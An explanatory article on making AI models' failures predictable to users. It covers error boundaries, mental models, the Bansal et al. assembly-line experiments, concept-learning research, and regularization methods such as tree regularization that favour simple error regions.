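# Training AI models so that users can predict where they fail

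## Error regions and why it matters that users can learn them

A machine-learning model that gives people advice will sometimes be wrong. Its *error region* is the set of inputs on which it gives a wrong output. Some error regions follow a pattern that a user can learn. For example, a medical model might be wrong about old patients with high blood pressure and right about everyone else. In other models, the errors are scattered among the correct answers, and nobody can predict the next one. Developers usually train and compare models by accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, but two models with the same accuracy can differ completely in how predictable their errors are.

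*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes predictability as a separate research field, illustrates the point with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six score 62.5% on average over the same range of roads and weather. One system's results depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how thick the fog is, so a passenger needs only one fact to judge whether a trip will go well. With two other systems, the passenger needs both facts. With the last two, no simple combination of the facts helps much. A passenger who can decide whether to make each trip would do far better with either of the first two systems than with either of the last two.

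### Advice, decision and reward

Much of the research uses a simple setting that *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls AI-advised human decision making. A model and a person repeat the same cycle. The model *h* receives an input *x*, such as the record of a patient who is about to leave hospital, and recommends an action, *h(x)*. Here, it recommends whether to enrol the patient in a costly outpatient programme, based on whether it expects the patient to be back within 30 days. The doctor accepts the recommendation or overrides it. The resulting reward depends on what the doctor did, what would have been best, and other factors such as time. The total reward over many rounds is the *team performance*. The doctor also uses the rewards as feedback and gradually learns when to believe the model.

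The *error boundary* is a function, *f(x, h(x))* → {true, false}, that returns true when the model's output is correct and false when it is wrong. It separates the error region from everything else, and is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates the model's outputs from one another. In the hospital, the decision boundary separates the patients the model would enrol from those it would not. Each group can include both patients the model gets right and patients it gets wrong, and the error boundary separates these.

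When a model has only two possible outputs, its error region can be pictured as the area between the line the model draws and the line that would have sorted the patients correctly. A model with a very simple decision rule may therefore still have a complicated error region, because the correct line is complicated. Reading the model's rule is not enough to tell a user where it fails.

Instead of *f*, the user has a *mental model*, which is a belief about which inputs the AI model will get right. Bansal and colleagues write it as *m(x′)* → {true, false}, where *x′* stands for the features that the user can see, which may not be the ones the AI model uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take the prescribed pills, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the AI model may have test results that the doctor has not looked at. Psychologists also use "mental model"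 for a person's idea of how a device works inside, but here the term covers only beliefs about when the device fails. A richer version would give a probability instead of a yes or no, and would take the AI model's output and stated confidence into account.

Where *m* and *f* disagree, the user makes one of two mistakes. *Overreliance* is accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting the output when it is right. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measures of trust are a poor guide to whether people rely on a model in the right cases. Counting how often people agree with a model is not enough either, because someone who accepts every output of a very accurate model will usually be right without having shown any ability to tell its good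 advice from its bad.

### What a known error region is worth

The game that Bansal and colleagues built for their experiments shows the value of a good mental model in money. A player earns 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Overriding a recommendation earns nothing, whether or not it was correct, because the effort of getting the right answer another way cancels out the gain. The penalty is large in order to imitate decisions in which a mistake does much more harm than a success does good.

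Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. A player who always accepts its recommendations earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. A player who always overrides also earns nothing. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* that players can do better only by learning when to trust the model. A player who knows the error region exactly accepts the 80% of recommendations that are right, overrides the rest, and earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents a round.

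Partial knowledge of the error region also helps. A player who has spotted only half of it still accepts 10 wrong answers in every 100 rounds and averages 1.6 cents per round. A player who draws it too wide, and overrides 20 good answers along with the 20 bad ones, averages 2.4 cents. With these payoffs, it is better to be too suspicious than too trusting, even if the suspicious player misjudges twice as many answers.

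If a model is 90% accurate but nobody can foresee its errors, a player does best by accepting every answer, which earns 2 cents a round. That is less than a player can earn with the 80% model by knowing its error region. The model with unforeseeable errors would need 96% accuracy to match that. The size of the effect depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer cost 4 cents instead of 16, accepting everything from the 80% model would already earn 2.4 cents, and knowing the error region would add only 0.8.

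The game also assumes that the person can always get the right answer by other means. Most doctors and judges cannot. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for the more usual case, in which the person is fallible as well. Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *q* the model's. Let HR be the rate at which the person takes the model's advice when the person was wrong and the model right, and FAR the rate at which the person takes it when the person was right and the model wrong. The accuracy of the final decisions is then

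*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − FAR) + (1 − *p*)*q* · HR.

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and a model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the person always defers, they follow all of the model's correct advice (HR = 1) and all of its wrong advice (FAR = 1), and the pair is right 80% of the time, like the model alone. If the person never listens, both rates are 0 and the pair is right 70% of the time. If the person follows the advice only when it is right, HR is 1, FAR is 0, and the pair is right 94% of the time. Urging people to trust the model more, or less, tends to move both rates in the same direction. To raise HR while lowering FAR, people need a way to tell good advice from bad, and a learnable error region gives them one.

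### What makes an error region easy or hard to learn

Bansal and colleagues single out two properties of the error boundary and one of the task.

*Parsimony* is the simplicity of the error boundary. To make it countable, they describe the error region by a logical formula: a list of alternatives joined by "or", in which each alternative (a conjunction) is a set of conditions joined by "and", and each condition (a literal) gives a feature one value. Strictly, *f* is true where the model is right, but the formulas describe the places where it goes wrong. A hospital model might fail on patients for whom

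(age = old and blood pressure = high) or (age = young and blood pressure = low).

That is two conjunctions of two literals each. A model that fails only on young patients with low blood pressure has a more parsimonious boundary, with one conjunction of two literals.

The number of conditions in a formula depends on the vocabulary. A doctor who already thinks in terms of "blood pressure that is usual for the patient's age" could remember the first formula as a single condition. Bansal and colleagues chose logical formulas so that they could vary complexity in a controlled way, and they acknowledge that a real error boundary can take any mathematical form.

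*Stochasticity* is how much errors and successes remain mixed on each side of the boundary as the user can describe it. If the model is wrong about every young patient with low blood pressure and right about everybody else, the boundary is clean. If it is right about 10% of those young patients, the boundary is more stochastic. Stochasticity is measured by the chance of an error when the formula applies and the chance when it does not, which are 1 and 0 for a clean boundary.

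The 80% model might instead err on only 70% of the inputs that satisfy the formula, which make up a fifth of all inputs, and make its remaining mistakes elsewhere. A player who knows the formula and overrides the model whenever the formula applies would then accept 74 right answers and 6 wrong ones in every 100 rounds. Earnings would drop from 3.2 cents a round to 2 cents.

Bansal and colleagues give three sources of stochasticity:

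- **Generalization.** To avoid fitting accidents of the training data, a learning method may settle for a smoother rule and give up some cases close to the decision boundary. The errors there can look haphazard.
- **Mismatch between what the model sees and what the user sees.** Two patients who differ in the model's data may look identical to the doctor, who then cannot understand why the model succeeds on one and fails on the other.
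- **Noise in the outcome.** Two patients with the same record may fare differently, for reasons that no available feature captures. A model that gives both the same prediction must be wrong about one of them.

Training cannot address all of these sources equally well. A developer can choose a different rule or show the user more of what the model sees, but noise in the outcome sets a limit that only better data could change. The two properties can also conflict, since a simpler description of the error region may leave more exceptions inside and outside it.

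*Task dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each input. The more features there are, the more patterns a user has to search through to learn where the model fails. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible error regions of the form "this feature has this value and that feature has that value", and ten features allow 180. Extra features may make the model more accurate but also make its failures harder to work out, so Bansal and colleagues advise developers to weigh these two effects for each feature they add.

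Users also come to a tool with expectations. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *alignment*, how well a tool's abilities match what people expect, from *clarity*, how clearly people see those abilities. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because the user can generalize from fewer examples. But users can also gain clarity without alignment, through experience or because a pattern is easy to notice. A tool doesn't have to resemble a person for people to understand its abilities. For example, people know that calculators are very good at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation.

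In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool draw diagrams, then bid money for the chance to use it. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that both patterns of errors were about equally easy to notice. They did not vary how easy the patterns were to learn, and they propose testing that next.

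### From trust in automation to error boundaries

The concern predates modern machine learning. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse, roughly what later authors call overreliance and underreliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

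Lee and See argued that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. In their account, appropriate trust is partly a matter of *specificity*, meaning that people should base their trust on the abilities of particular functions and adjust it to the situation, instead of trusting the whole machine to the same degree. They also reported that, in studies of process control, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged operators' trust more than a large but constant error did. Operators could work around a systematic fault once they understood it. Lee and See suggested that a simpler and less capable system might sometimes serve people better than a more capable one that they could not understand, but left the trade-off for others to investigate.

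Bansal and colleagues made this general advice usable for developers of machine-learning models by describing the error region mathematically. With that description, a developer can compare two models of similar accuracy by how learnable their failures are, or add a preference for learnable failures to the training objective. They tested the idea on paid workers who played the game described above, and found that simple, clean boundaries improved team performance.

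Their setting is narrow, with a single recommendation that is either right or wrong. Open-ended output is harder to sort this way. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, handle this by judging errors by their effect on a task. Participants hear French sentences, see a machine translation of each, and decide which sentences to send for professional re-translation at a cost. A separate system then answers a question from the finished text. Even a small slip is a serious error if it changes the answer, but a clumsy phrase that leaves the answer intact does no harm.

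### Three remedies

There are three ways to help when users misjudge where a model fails. Developers can change the model so that its errors fall in a region that users can learn. Developers or others can leave the model as it is and teach users where it fails. Or the model can signal uncertainty through a confidence score, a warning or a refusal to answer, so that users don't need to remember any pattern. Lee and See had already recommended the first, by simplifying the algorithms, and the second, by showing operators the system's past performance and training them on its expected reliability.

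Later work has concentrated on helping users judge AI output and on having systems signal their reliability. *Show me the evidence* (2026) sorts the main approaches to overreliance into two groups: pushing people to weigh the evidence for themselves, and helping them understand the system's reliability through explanations or statements of certainty. Neither changes where the errors fall. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines predictability as whether a system can recognize when it is likely to fail, which covers only signalling. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) gives more attention to the model itself. It recommends that developers help users know when to trust a system, preserve users' mental models when they update it, and train it for team performance.

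Each remedy has a weakness. Changing the model may reduce its accuracy, and users still have to discover the pattern or be told about it. Teaching works only if the existing errors have a pattern simple enough to teach. A signal of doubt requires the least from the user, and in the 80% example a perfect one would be worth the full 3.2 cents from the first round. But an imperfect signal has its own error region, where the model is confident and wrong. This problem is hard to avoid with language models. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that these models tend to state fabrications in the same fluent and assured tone as facts, and cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six non-existent cases.

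The remedies can also support one another. Bansal and colleagues expect a simple error boundary to be easier for both people and statistical methods to learn, which should help produce trustworthy confidence scores. However, none of the remedies replaces competence. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so it treats predictability as something to balance against performance.

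## Experiments on how people learn where a model fails

Bansal and colleagues used the game described above to test whether people learn simple, clean error boundaries more easily. Objects that differ in features such as colour, shape and size pass the player one at a time on an assembly line, and the player has to say whether each is defective. An AI adviser called Marvin makes a recommendation, which the player can accept, or the player can press a "Compute" button to get the right answer. The player receives feedback and payment after each choice.

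The software randomly chooses the rule that separates good objects from defective ones, so players cannot work out for themselves which objects are defective, and knowing about assembly lines does not help. They can get a high score only by learning when Marvin is wrong.

The researchers choose a formula, such as "small and circle", and make Marvin err on the objects that fit it, rather than training it as a model. This gives them full control over the error boundary. The experiments therefore test whether the shape of a boundary affects how people learn it, but not whether any training method could produce a useful model with such a boundary.

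The researchers hired 25 workers for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them an average of $20 an hour. Because some features are more noticeable than others, workers in the same condition received different formulas of the same form. For example, Marvin might fail on red squares for one worker and on blue circles for another.

To remove spam, the researchers then dropped the workers who scored in the bottom quarter, which would leave about 19 per condition. This rule would also remove workers who tried hard but never found the pattern, and the harder conditions presumably had more of them. The published results therefore probably make learning look somewhat easier than it was. The paper presents the scores as graphs and reports no significance tests, so small differences between conditions deserve little weight.

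### How one worker learned "small circles"

On average, workers' earnings moved closer to the best possible score over the rounds. One worker's record shows how this happened. The worker could see three features, and Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else.

After an early loss on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles. That rule was too narrow, and the worker lost money on small blue circles several times before learning to override those too. Then the worker accepted a recommendation on a small red circle and lost again. The worker seemed to learn to treat all small circles alike only after that loss. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45, and the worker made none after that last loss.

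Bansal and colleagues call a mental model like "small red circles" *over-fitted*, because it misses part of the error region. An *over-generalized* mental model, such as "all small shapes", includes objects that Marvin gets right. Under the game's payoffs, wrongly accepting costs more than wrongly overriding, but players may be slower to notice over-generalizing because they never see the money they missed. A person who fixes on the wrong feature too early can have both faults at once.

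### Conjunctions, features and literals

Workers scored higher when the error region was a single conjunction, such as "red and square", than when it was two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. With one conjunction and a fixed number of features, scores rose with the number of literals. Bansal and colleagues attribute this last result to the errors becoming more specific.

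The result about literals fits poorly with the idea of parsimony, since a formula with more literals is more complex and ought to be harder to learn. A likely explanation is that Marvin was wrong less often when the formula had more literals. Suppose each feature has two equally common values. An error region with one literal then covers half of all objects, one with two covers a quarter, and one with three covers an eighth. Marvin would be right 50%, 75% and 87.5% of the time, and a worker who knew the region exactly would earn 2, 3 and 3.5 cents a round. Scores would therefore rise with the number of literals even if every worker learned every formula immediately.

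The comparison between one conjunction and two has the same problem. Red squares make up a quarter of the objects, while red squares and small circles together make up half. A perfect player would earn 3 cents a round in the first case and 2 in the second.

The researchers could have kept Marvin's accuracy constant by changing how often each kind of object appeared, and the software lets them set its performance. They conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" led to different team performance. But they don't report the share of objects inside the error region, so a reader cannot tell whether accuracy was constant across the conditions. The result about visible features is the safest of the three, because adding an irrelevant feature does not change how many objects are red squares. It makes Marvin's failures harder to find without making them more frequent.

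### Errors on both sides of the boundary

The experiments described so far used clean boundaries. To vary stochasticity, Bansal and colleagues changed the chances of an error outside and inside the region that the formula describes. They compared a clean boundary (0, 1), where errors never occur outside the region and always occur inside it, with (0, 0.85), (0, 0.7) and (0.15, 0.85). Only the last setting has errors on both sides of the boundary.

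If the chance of an error is *e*, accepting a recommendation earns on average 4(1 − *e*) − 16*e* = 4 − 20*e* cents. Overriding earns nothing, so the best policy is to accept whenever *e* is below 0.2. In all four settings, this means overriding Marvin inside the region and accepting everywhere else. The table lists the value of accepting inside and outside the region, Marvin's accuracy if the region covers a quarter of the objects, and what the best policy would earn if Marvin's accuracy were 80% in every setting.

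| Setting (outside, inside) | Accepting inside, cents | Accepting outside, cents | Accuracy if the region covers a quarter | Best earnings per round at 80% accuracy, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −16 | +4 | 75% | 3.2 |
| (0, 0.85) | −13 | +4 | 79% | 3.1 |
| (0, 0.7) | −10 | +4 | 82.5% | 2.9 |
| (0.15, 0.85) | −13 | +1 | 67.5% | 0.9 |

In the one-sided settings, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. In the two-sided setting, it stayed close to 50%. The low ceiling on earnings cannot explain this difference, because the measure is how often workers chose correctly, not how much they earned. Even if the researchers judged choices with hindsight, that would not explain it either, because a worker who followed the formula would still have matched hindsight in 85% of rounds.

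The settings differ in how much a player can learn from each round. With a clean boundary, a failure on a large blue circle rules out every formula that does not cover large blue circles, and a success rules out every formula that does. In the (0, 0.85) and (0, 0.7) settings, a success no longer rules out any formula, but a failure still does, so the player can find the region by looking for what the failures have in common. In the (0.15, 0.85) setting, no single outcome rules out any formula. If the region covers a quarter of the objects, 35% of Marvin's errors fall outside it, so looking for what all the errors have in common will not reveal the region.

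Players' earnings are also a poor guide to the right policy. Accepting outside the region is still correct, but it earns only 1 cent on average, and one error cancels the gains from four successes. After accepting four recommendations outside the region, 48% of players would have lost money overall. After ten, 46% would have broken even or lost money. A player who gave up on Marvin at that point would be responding reasonably to their results, but those results would be due to bad luck.

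One-sided noise also did some harm. The (0, 0.7) setting had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the workers trusted it. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that noise makes it harder to trust Marvin and to learn the right mental model. Some of that distrust may have been sensible, because Marvin is right 30% of the time inside the region, and a player who knows the formula should override it there.

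A developer who cannot remove all the noise from a model's errors may still be able to keep the noise on one side, so that the model is unreliable in a region users know about and dependable outside it. These results suggest that users could learn to work with such a model. But the experiment used only one two-sided setting, and its 15% error rate is close to the 20% at which accepting stops being worthwhile. People might have done much better with milder penalties or an error rate of 2% outside the region.

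### Why simple rules are easier to learn

Learning where Marvin fails is an example of what psychologists call concept learning, in which a person works out from examples what belongs to a category, in this case "objects Marvin gets wrong". Psychologists have studied such tasks for decades, and one classic experiment includes a control that the Marvin game may lack.

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to learn to sort eight objects, which differed in three two-valued features, into two groups of four. There are only six ways to divide the objects like this, if divisions that differ only by swapping features or values count as the same. If each division represents a model that gets one of the two groups wrong, all six models are wrong on half of the objects, so any difference in how fast people learn must come from how the errors are arranged across the features.

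The original study tested only six people. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students, each of whom learned two of the six divisions. Much like Marvin's players, the students classified one object at a time and got feedback after each. They continued until they had classified four consecutive sets of eight objects without an error.

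The six types had the same order of difficulty as in 1961. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) proposed that this order reflects each category's *Boolean complexity*. A category of this kind can be written as a formula that lists all its members, and a shorter formula often picks out the same objects. The Boolean complexity is the number of literals in the shortest such formula. The table translates the six types into errors that Marvin might make.

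| Type | Example of an error region | Literals, by Feldman's count | Average trials to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All circles | 1 | 44 |
| II | Red squares and blue circles | 4 | 85 |
| III | Red squares and small circles | 6 | 122 |
| IV | Objects with at least two of the traits red, square and small | 6 | 127 |
| V | All squares, except that the small blue square changes places with the small blue circle | 6 | 134 |
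| VI | Objects with one or all three of the traits red, square and small | 10 | over 190 |

The worker who learned about small circles shortened a rule in this way. "Small red circles or small blue circles" takes six literals. Since colour makes no difference, "small circles" picks out the same objects with two. The worker knew both halves of the longer rule, then did worse before finding the shorter one.

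Feldman then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members in the smaller group. Participants studied all the examples and non-examples of an imaginary species of amoeba together for a fixed time, then classified each one. They did worse on more complex categories.

Participants also did better when the smaller group was labelled "examples". If this carries over to AI advisers, users of a fairly accurate model should find it easier to learn a description of where it fails than one of where it works. Complexity and labelling together explained about half of the variation in performance. The unexplained variation was largest for categories with four features, so the number of conditions is not an exact measure of difficulty.

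The table's count of six literals for Type III is also too high. Feldman used approximate methods to shorten the formulas, because finding the shortest one is computationally hard in general. "Red and square, or small and circle" describes the Type III region with four literals, as many as Type II needs. Bansal and colleagues used this same formula as their example of two conjunctions. The hospital example from the previous section, old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low, is Type II. Both types have two conjunctions of two literals each, so a simple count ranks them as equally parsimonious, but the students needed over 40% more trials to learn Type III.

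Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had suggested a reason: only two features matter in Type II, so people can learn to ignore the third, but in Type III they have to pay attention to all three. A developer measuring how easy an error region is to learn should therefore probably count the different features in its description as well as the conditions.

Most real error regions are not defined by yes-or-no features. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) extended the theory to a wide range of two-dimensional categories, some highly irregular, and found that the length of a category's description gave a good account of how well people learned it. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* proposes that people settle on the simplest category that fits the examples they have seen. The small-circles worker started with a more complicated rule than necessary, which does not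 quite fit this proposal, but one worker's record is weak evidence either way.

### Later experiments on patterns of error

Few researchers have followed up the Marvin experiments by varying the pattern of errors directly. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, also notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of errors. Its premise is that a team's performance depends both on the system's accuracy and on how well people can detect its errors and understand its behavior.

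*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that held accuracy fixed while changing which sentences were misclassified. Participants read 30 sentences from product descriptions, each labelled as describing a jacket or a laptop. Ten sentences were easy for people to classify, ten were difficult, and ten were so vague that people split about evenly. Three imaginary classifiers each made eight mistakes, for an accuracy of 73%. One made all its mistakes on the easy sentences, one on the difficult ones and one on the vague ones. Each classifier had 45 participants.

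Participants estimated the three classifiers' accuracy at 66%, 73% and 78%. They caught almost every mistake on the easy sentences. On the impossible sentences, they agreed with 67% of the labels, although only two in ten were correct, so they must have accepted at least 59% of the wrong ones. Several said they accepted the label when in doubt.

Users are least able to notice a model's errors on cases that people also find hard, and they cannot learn from errors they never notice. This complicates the case for a model that fails only where people also struggle, even though such failures match what users expect. Papenmeier and colleagues gave participants no feedback, so their experiment measures whether people notice errors, not how they learn an error region over time.

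Anthis and colleagues also moved errors between easy and hard tasks, in the diagram experiment described earlier, and found little effect on what people would pay to use the tool. The number of errors mattered more, with average bids falling from 27 cents among people who had seen one error in ten to 21 cents among those who had seen five. But an average over all the tasks can hide learning, because someone who has worked out that the tool fails on easy diagrams should bid low on those and high on hard ones. For their next experiment, the researchers suggest tying errors to something people would hardly notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or scattering them at random. They expect that errors that are hard to spot will reduce reliance more than errors in unexpected places.

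### Feedback, expertise and real tasks

Marvin's players learned how they had done after every round, but many people who use AI don't get this feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of the questions with a language model. The model always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with the others.

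When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback the difference disappeared, and the unhelpful model persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. The unhelpful model was always wrong, so its error region was as simple as possible, with no conditions to remember, but people without feedback still failed to learn it. The trial was short, at five conversations, but it suggests that a simple error boundary does little to help people who never find out which answers were wrong.

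Most users also have no "Compute" button and rely on their own knowledge, which affects both what they decide and which errors they notice. *You Complete Me* describes studies in which people identified objects with an AI assistant whose expertise ranged from completely overlapping with theirs to perfectly complementing it. People have the most to gain from an AI with complementary expertise, but *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) points out that the AI's errors are then hard to spot because they occur where the person knows least.

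Bad AI advice can mislead professionals too. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) tested people on cases chosen because the AI was wrong. Accuracy fell from a baseline of 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task. The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the smaller drop.

In the art task, people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). This would be expected if they were suspicious of the AI in general, whereas people who had learned its error region would do well in both cases. In a separate task, the AI's quality dropped partway through. Participants' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered, so they did adapt somewhat. But these experiments varied whether the AI was right, not how simple its error region was, so they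 cannot show whether a dermatologist would learn a two-condition rule faster than a four-condition one.

Users may naturally become suspicious of a system as a whole. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, a set of slides on their experiments, Walsh and Feigh (2023) report that untrained users judged an AI's performance fairly accurately but tended to sort it into a few bins instead of placing it on a continuous scale. They warn that users may come to regard whole systems as "good" or "bad". A user who thinks that way does not separate the cases where a system fails from the rest, even when the error region is simple.

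It would help to ask people directly what they have learned, since their choices alone can mislead. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a design for doing this. Operators decide whether to carry out or abort a planned trajectory, with advice from an AI that is right 60% of the time and fails in specific weather conditions. Some operators receive extra information about the context. The experiment distinguishes whether operators notice that the AI is giving bad advice from whether they can tell under what circumstances it does so, which a score would combine.

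Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, in *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust*, propose a naval game with two AI advisers in which each decision affects the choices available later. After every round, players would answer a questionnaire about whether they had noticed a pattern in the advisers' errors, such as more mistakes when two opponents are present. Delayed consequences should make such patterns harder to find than in the Marvin game, where each reward follows from one decision.

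People who answer such a questionnaire correctly may still make bad decisions. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) reports that people sometimes misapplied on-screen rules about an AI's errors.

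## Training penalties that favour simple error regions

In the Marvin game, the researchers wrote the rule for the adviser's mistakes themselves. A developer of a real model has to produce a simple error region through training. The usual way to give a model an extra property is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = task loss + λ × complexity of the error boundary.

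The task loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are. The number λ sets how much task loss the developer will accept for a simpler boundary, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

Bansal and colleagues suggested this approach in 2019, along with the alternative of setting a fixed limit on complexity. They wrote that more work was needed on algorithms that produce simple, clean error boundaries. As of late 2026, no published method appears to train a model to have a simple error boundary. Researchers have instead trained networks to give simple outputs and trained models to hand some cases to people. Other work, such as *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), leaves the model unchanged and teaches users its failure patterns.

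### What the penalty has to measure

To compute the penalty, a developer would first run the current model on cases with known answers and mark each output right or wrong. These cases should be kept out of the training data, because a large network can get almost all of its training cases right, and its few remaining errors on them may look nothing like the ones users will meet.

The developer would then fit a short list of rules or a small decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions) to predict the marks. Either one may use only features the user can see, since errors that depend on anything else would look random to them.

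The next step is to measure the rule, and its size alone will not do. When errors are scattered, no question helps to predict them, so a well-pruned tree shrinks to the single statement "the model is right". That is the smallest tree possible, and the least learnable error region would count as the simplest. The penalty therefore has to cover the errors and successes that remain mixed together as well. One way to do this is to define complexity as the smallest value, over all rules, of

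conditions in the rule + μ × exceptions to the rule.

An exception is an error that the rule misses or a correct output that it wrongly flags, and μ is the number of conditions that one exception counts as.

The table compares three hypothetical models that each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The one-rule model is wrong on all 100 old patients with high blood pressure and on nobody else. The five-rule model is wrong on everyone in five separate groups of 20 patients, each defined by a conjunction of two conditions. The third model's errors are scattered. The table uses the error rate as the task loss, with λ = 0.001 and μ = 0.2. The last column applies the Marvin game's payoffs to a user who has learned one conjunction, if there is one to learn.

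| Model | Conditions | Exceptions | Complexity | Total loss | Earnings per round, cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-rule | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.102 | 3.6 |
| Five-rule | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.110 | 2.3 |
| Scattered | 0 | 100 | 20 | 0.120 | 2.0 |

Training on accuracy alone would score the three models equally. With the penalty, the five-rule model would have to cut its errors to 92 to match the one-rule model, and the scattered model to 85. Learning each of the five-rule model's conjunctions adds about 0.3 cents a round to the user's earnings, which reach 3.6 cents only after the user has learned all five.

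These results depend on μ as well as λ. At μ = 0.05, treating 20 errors as exceptions adds less complexity than a conjunction that covers them. The five-rule and scattered models then both have a complexity of 5, so they receive the same penalty.

The penalty also creates an incentive to make more errors, because a model that is right about a few patients inside its error region can make the region simpler by getting them wrong too. In this example, each extra error adds 0.001 to the task loss and removes only 0.0002 from the penalty term, so the total loss rises. It would fall if λ × μ were above 0.001. A developer who wants very clean boundaries therefore has to check whether the penalty is making the model wrong about cases it would otherwise get right.

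Last, the penalty must have a usable gradient. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, the numbers that determine their outputs, and the gradient shows which adjustments reduce the loss. But a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change whether an output is right or whether a tree has a particular branch, so the penalty doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

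### Tree regularization

The closest worked-out algorithm comes from Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*. They wanted neural networks whose predictions a person could work out by hand in a reasonable time. Their method, *tree regularization*, penalizes a network if it takes a large decision tree to imitate it:

1. Run the network on a set of training inputs and record its yes-or-no outputs.
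2. Fit a decision tree that reproduces those outputs, and prune branches that do not help on separate data.
3. Count the questions that the tree asks about each input and take the average. This is the *average path length*.
4. Train a second, small network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights.
5. Add λ times this estimate to the task loss and adjust the first network's weights by gradient descent.

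The penalty uses average path length rather than the total number of questions in the tree because a tree may need long branches for only a few unusual inputs.

The fourth step solves the gradient problem by replacing the true path length, which jumps as the weights change, with a smooth estimate from the second network, called the *surrogate*. Each of the surrogate's training examples pairs a complete set of weights with its path length, and training minimizes the squared difference between the estimated and true path lengths.

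Each training step of the main network produces only one such pair, so Wu and colleagues added pairs from random weights and from separate runs without the penalty. They also discarded old pairs, because the main network's early weights are of little use for predicting its later behaviour. A surrogate with 25 hidden units worked well, but one with 100 fitted its examples closely for a while and then got worse.

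Surrogate training increased training time only modestly. On speech data, one pass through the training set took 3,977 seconds with surrogate training and 2,116 without. The researchers retrained the surrogate only once every 25 passes, so the average was 2,191 seconds.

They tested the method on three real tasks, using networks that read a sequence one step at a time:

- **Sepsis.** From hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 vital signs and lab results, the network predicted five outcomes, including death in hospital and the need for mechanical ventilation.
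- **HIV.** From the records of 53,236 patients, it predicted 15 outcomes, such as whether a therapy would work.
- **Speech.** From recordings of 630 speakers of American English, it picked out sounds that stop the flow of air, such as "b" and "g".

The table gives results for speech. AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

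| Model | Average path length | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no tree penalty | 69 | 0.962 |
| Network, λ = 10 | 47 | 0.929 |
| Network, λ = 500 | 28 | 0.900 |
| Network, λ = 700 | 25 | 0.863 |
| Network, λ = 1,000 | 17 | 0.708 |
| Decision tree trained directly on the task | 59 | 0.867 |

Wu and colleagues describe their networks as easier to simulate "without sacrificing predictive power". This is true compared with standard penalties on the size of the weights. For speech, at path lengths of 20 to 30, the AUC was 0.05 to 0.1 higher with tree regularization than with those penalties. But the strong penalties clearly reduced accuracy compared with the unpenalized network.

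A moderate penalty can shorten the path length without lowering the AUC. In the sepsis task, λ = 70 cut the combined path length for the five outcomes from 94 to 61, while the AUC for ventilation went from 0.878 to 0.881. A stronger penalty cut the path length to 26, but the AUC fell to 0.675.

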